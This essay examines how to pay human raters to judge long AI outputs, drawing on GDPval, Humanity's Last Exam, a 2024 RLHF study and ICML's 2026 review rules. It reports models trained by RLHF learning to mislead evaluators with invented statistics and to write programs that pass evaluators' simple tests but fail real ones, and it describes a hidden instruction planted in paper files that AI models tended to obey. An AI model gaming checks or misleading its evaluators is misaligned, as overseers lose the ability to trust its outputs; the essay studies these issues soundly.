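GDPval relied most on selecting good people. Fewer than 10% of applicants were accepted to contribute tasks. Contributors needed at least four years' experience in their occupation, and averaged 14. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. Patwardhan and colleagues say only that the pay was good. People who wrote excellent tasks could become reviewers of other people's tasks, and the best reviewers could become lead reviewers. Promotion can reward quality without a formula for measuring it, but the reward comes slowly, so it depends on people expecting the project to last.

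Additional experts did the grading and wrote detailed justifications for their choices. For each model, Patwardhan and colleagues collected nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 in all. If each comparison had taken as long as a first grading, they would have cost about $170,000 per model. The real cost was probably lower, because graders could rank several models' work together and would already know a task when they graded it again. OpenAI also built an automated grader, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time, five percentage points less than the experts agreed with one another.

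Both kinds of agreement were highest for the weakest models, whose work was easy to tell from a professional's. So the comparisons get harder as models improve, even if graders are just as careful.

None of these projects varied the pay while keeping everything else the same, so a developer can't use them to estimate how much another $50 would improve accuracy. GDPval's 71% agreement might have been 60% with less experienced graders, or 75% with a bonus. METR's participants might have succeeded just as often without a bonus. The projects do show that people will do careful-looking work for many hours under these terms, and Humanity's Last Exam shows where a design probably went wrong.

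### Evaluators who tried and were still misled

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known evidence that people can evaluate AI outputs badly even when they try. The researchers used reinforcement learning from human feedback, or an imitation of it, to train two small language models, one to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and the other to write short programs. They then tested whether people could tell right outputs from wrong ones, using outputs from before and after the training.

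The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers and editors, and ten students with programming experience. The readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. The programmers had ten minutes and could run the program on their own test inputs. The researchers trained two versions of the question-answering model, one with a reward model built from judgments of similar answers and the other with a general reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes.

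| Task and training | Wrong verdicts before training | Wrong verdicts after | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specialised reward model | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training made people approve of the outputs more often, by between 6 and 14 percentage points, but hardly made the outputs more correct. In the first row, people became less accurate than random guessing.

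Wen and colleagues checked whether people had put less effort into judging the trained models' outputs. The readers used the full three minutes both before and after the models were trained. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety. Errors rose for at least 71% of the evaluators in each version of the experiment, so the result did not come from a few gullible people.

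The pay did not encourage effort especially well. Readers earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, so a perfect judge would have made only 75 cents more per question than someone who guessed. The programmers' pay also depended on how confident they said they were. A verdict given with full confidence paid $9 if correct and $1 if wrong, while one given with 75% confidence paid $4 or $2. A programmer who was 70% sure would have averaged $6.60 by claiming full confidence and $3.40 by claiming 75%. Yet after training, the increase in wrongly accepted programs came mainly from people who chose 75%, so they do not seem to have been calculating how to maximise their pay.

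Within the time limits, more effort probably could not have prevented many of the readers' errors. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words, which take about 15 minutes to read at a normal speed. In three minutes, even the most diligent reader could cover only a fifth of the passage. More time should have helped, since the official answers came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit. A bonus can encourage readers to spend more time only if the developer removes the limit.

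The programmers had a different problem. In a pilot study, people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, without large numbers or other awkward inputs. Wen and colleagues therefore trained the model by rewarding it when its programs passed two of the simplest tests. It learned to write programs that passed the tests people tended to write but failed others. One of these programs passed every test that an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. It would have passed four tests picked at random from the benchmark only about once in 200 tries. Writing more tests of the same simple kind would have added work for little benefit. The programmers needed guidance on which kinds of test to write, or a tool that generated them.

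Careful labels did not protect the question-answering model in training either. The specialised reward model learned from people who were asked to do their best and had no time limit, but errors rose by 15.6 points after training with it, compared with 7.4 points for the general one. The two reward models also differed in other ways, so this doesn't show that careful labels made things worse. When the researchers rewarded models for actually being correct, the models improved, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. The gap between the reward and the truth caused the harm, and the raters' effort accounts for only part of that gap.

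These models were tiny by current standards, so the 2024 percentages should not be applied to current systems. The distinction still applies between errors that more effort would prevent and errors that need more time, better tools or a different training signal.

### Remedies for long judgments

Developers can respond by making the work easier to check or by changing who gets paid for finding mistakes. Most of these proposals have a clear rationale but little direct evidence.

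Splitting a long task turns one judgment into several that someone can check. If a developer divides each three-hour task into twelve 15-minute questions, such as whether a cited source contains a particular figure, five tasks a week become 60 questions, and gold questions and linear pay are practical again. But a rater who gets each question right 97% of the time will get all twelve right on only 69% of the tasks. Checking the pieces separately can also miss faults in the whole, such as a conclusion that doesn't follow from a report's accurate figures. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that each task should be the responsibility of one person, so the developer should make one person responsible for the overall verdict.

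An error is often quick to confirm once someone has found it, and paying raters for the errors they locate takes advantage of this. A rater might take three hours to discover that a memo relies on an overturned ruling, and an expert could confirm it in ten minutes for $17. The written report also shows that someone read as far as the error, which a verdict alone does not.

Humanity's Last Exam later ran a bounty of this kind. Scale AI invited people to report major errors in the questions and answers until March 21, 2025. Reports had to include enough detail for the organisers to confirm them. Typos earned nothing, and only the first person to report an error could be paid. The organisers decided which reports qualified and how much to pay. This discretion protects them against frivolous claims, but someone who searches carefully and finds a major error may still not be paid. Someone who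 expects the organisers to reject half of all valid reports, or to have already received half of them, will value the bounty at half its size.

FutureHouse published its audit after the bounty had closed, so the bounty seems to have left many disputed answers in the exam. It may still have removed a lot of errors, and nobody knows how many people searched carefully.

Bounties also pay nothing for confirming that work is good. Suppose 20% of reports contain a serious error and a careful rater finds it 60% of the time. The rater would find an error in 12% of tasks, so the bounty would have to be $1,250 for the rater to average $150 per three-hour task. If only 2% of reports contained an error, it would have to be $12,500. Few raters would accept such uncertain pay. A developer can combine a smaller bounty with a flat fee, or plant errors so that raters find them more often.

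Another option is to pay a second reviewer for overturning the first one's verdict. This gives the first reviewer a reason to be careful and the second a reason not to approve the work without checking it. But careful reviewers also overturn each other. GDPval reports that when other experts re-examined comparisons that OpenAI's GPT-5 model had lost to a human professional, 23% of their ratings put GPT-5's work ahead. A developer that fined graders for every reversal would therefore regularly fine honest ones. Reviewers paid for reversals would also have a reason to reverse close calls, so a third expert would have to confirm that the first verdict was clearly wrong.

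Paying second reviewers for each confirmed reversal can't eliminate errors by itself, even if confirmation is perfect. If a second review costs $300 worth of time and each confirmed reversal pays $1,500, reviewing is worthwhile only when at least one verdict in five is wrong. If fewer are wrong, second reviewers have reason to stop looking, and first reviewers can take less care again. Adding a flat fee helps, but it brings back the original problem of paying for effort nobody can see. Mixing in some verdicts the developer knows are wrong would give second reviewers errors to find without relying on first reviewers' mistakes.

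Some answers become easy to check later. A court may rule on the legal question, a company may publish its results, or users may discover a flaw. The developer can hold back part of the pay until then. Humanity's Last Exam, for instance, could have paid each $5,000 prize only after an audit. A contributor who thought their answer had a 70% chance of passing would have expected $3,500, and each percentage point they added by rechecking it would have raised that expected pay by $50.

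Delaying pay weakens the incentive for raters who need the money now or don't trust the payer. A promise of $500 is worth at most $250 to someone who thinks there is an even chance of never receiving it. Raters have reason to doubt they will be paid if their projects end without warning or if they know a colleague who waited two years for his earnings. Many judgments also never get a clear answer, and a careless forecast can turn out to be right. Delayed pay works best with a stable group of experts who make many predictions.

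Debate helps the judge without adding another reviewer. Two people or AI models argue for opposite answers, and each has reason to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge can concentrate on a few disputed points instead of the whole report. The readers in the 2024 experiment saw an argument for only one side, sometimes with invented statistics that they found persuasive. An opponent might have pointed out that the statistics were not in the passage. But the model that had learned to persuade one reader might also learn to win debates. Wen and colleagues mention debate, task splitting and AI-written critiques as ways to help evaluators, but note that most studies of these aids had not tested them on subtle, misleading errors.

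A judge who reports doubt honestly is more useful than one who only picks a winner, because the developer can send the doubtful cases to someone else. The pay rule has to make honesty the best policy, which the rule for the programmers did not. One that does is

pay = stake × (1 − (reported confidence − truth)²),

where truth is 1 if the answer proves to be right and 0 if it is wrong. A judge who is 70% sure expects 79% of the stake by reporting 70%, and only 70% of it by claiming to be certain.

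This rule also rewards effort, but it requires a larger stake than paying only for correct verdicts. If two more hours of reading would raise the judge's confidence from 70% to 90%, the expected pay rises from 79% to 91% of the stake. If those hours are worth $100 to the judge, the stake has to be at least $833 to justify the reading, compared with $500 if the developer pays only for correct verdicts. The developer must also learn the truth in some cases before it can pay anyone, so debate still needs gold questions or delayed bonuses.

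### Peer reviewers who used AI

Scientific peer review offers evidence about long judgments from a large system that relies more on penalties than on pay. Reviewers, who are usually unpaid, are expected to read a paper closely, assess it and write up their reasons. Editors and conference organisers can seldom tell how carefully a reviewer has read the paper.

The 2026 rules of ICML, a leading machine learning conference, required authors to nominate, for each paper they submitted, a qualified person to review other submissions. Reviewers who failed in their duties could have all their own papers rejected. This threat resembles dismissal, but a reviewer with a paper under consideration always has something to lose.

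The conference also had two policies on reviewers' use of AI. One banned it completely, and the other let reviewers use it to understand papers and polish their reviews. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, report that everyone under the ban had either chosen it or said they would accept either policy. To catch violations, the organisers hid an instruction in each paper's file where a person reading normally would not see it. The instruction was for an AI to include two phrases in the review, which the organisers had picked at random from a list of 170,000.

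ICML found 795 reviews that broke the ban, about 1% of all reviews, by 506 people. Of these reviewers, 398 had been nominated by people with active submissions, and ICML rejected those 497 submissions, about 2% of the total. It also deleted the offending reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had used AI for more than half of their reviews.

The method is far less likely to accuse innocent people than someone judging by writing style. The organisers put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001, and a person checked every case. But the method misses many AI-written reviews. In tests, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. At 80%, 795 detections would imply about 1,000 reviews copied from an AI that had been given the file. Any reviewers who edited the AI's text or removed the instruction would add to that number, and the trick was public knowledge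 for most of the review period.

The threat should have been strong enough to deter most people. Suppose AI saves four hours on a review, and a rejection sets a paper's author back the equivalent of 100 hours in revision, delay and resubmission. A reviewer who weighs only these hours should obey the ban if the chance of being caught is above 4%. Those who broke it may have thought the chance was smaller, or may have used AI out of habit without considering the risk. Agarwal and colleagues did not compare reviewers under different penalties, so we can't tell from this case how many others the threat deterred.

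The punishment also affected people who had done nothing wrong. Co-authors lost their papers, and other authors lost reviews that the organisers then had to replace. Some of the punished reviewers were expected to stop responding, which would leave more work unfinished. A vendor that dismisses a rater halfway through a long task faces a smaller version of this problem.

AI developers could hide similar phrases in the documents they give to raters who write reasons for their verdicts. This would catch raters who have an AI write their reasons, but not those who skim the document and write a superficial assessment themselves. A rater who asks an AI to find a clause and then writes their own assessment would usually pass. Agarwal and colleagues say they did not judge the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions, so the 795 cases are evidence that reviewers broke their promises, not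 that their verdicts were careless.

In 2026, ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, instead allowed reviewers to use AI if they disclosed it, and held them responsible for whatever the AI produced. It also threatened to punish false or misleading claims whether or not AI was involved. This rule comes closer to penalising carelessness itself, but enforcing it requires someone to read the paper closely enough to notice that the review is wrong.

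ICML may eventually produce better evidence. According to its *LLM Policy*, the conference assigned policies at random, partly to compare their outcomes, and might publish the results. The comparison could show whether banning AI changes how people judge long, difficult work, at least among reviewers willing to accept either rule. It would not show what happens when reviewers are paid for being right.
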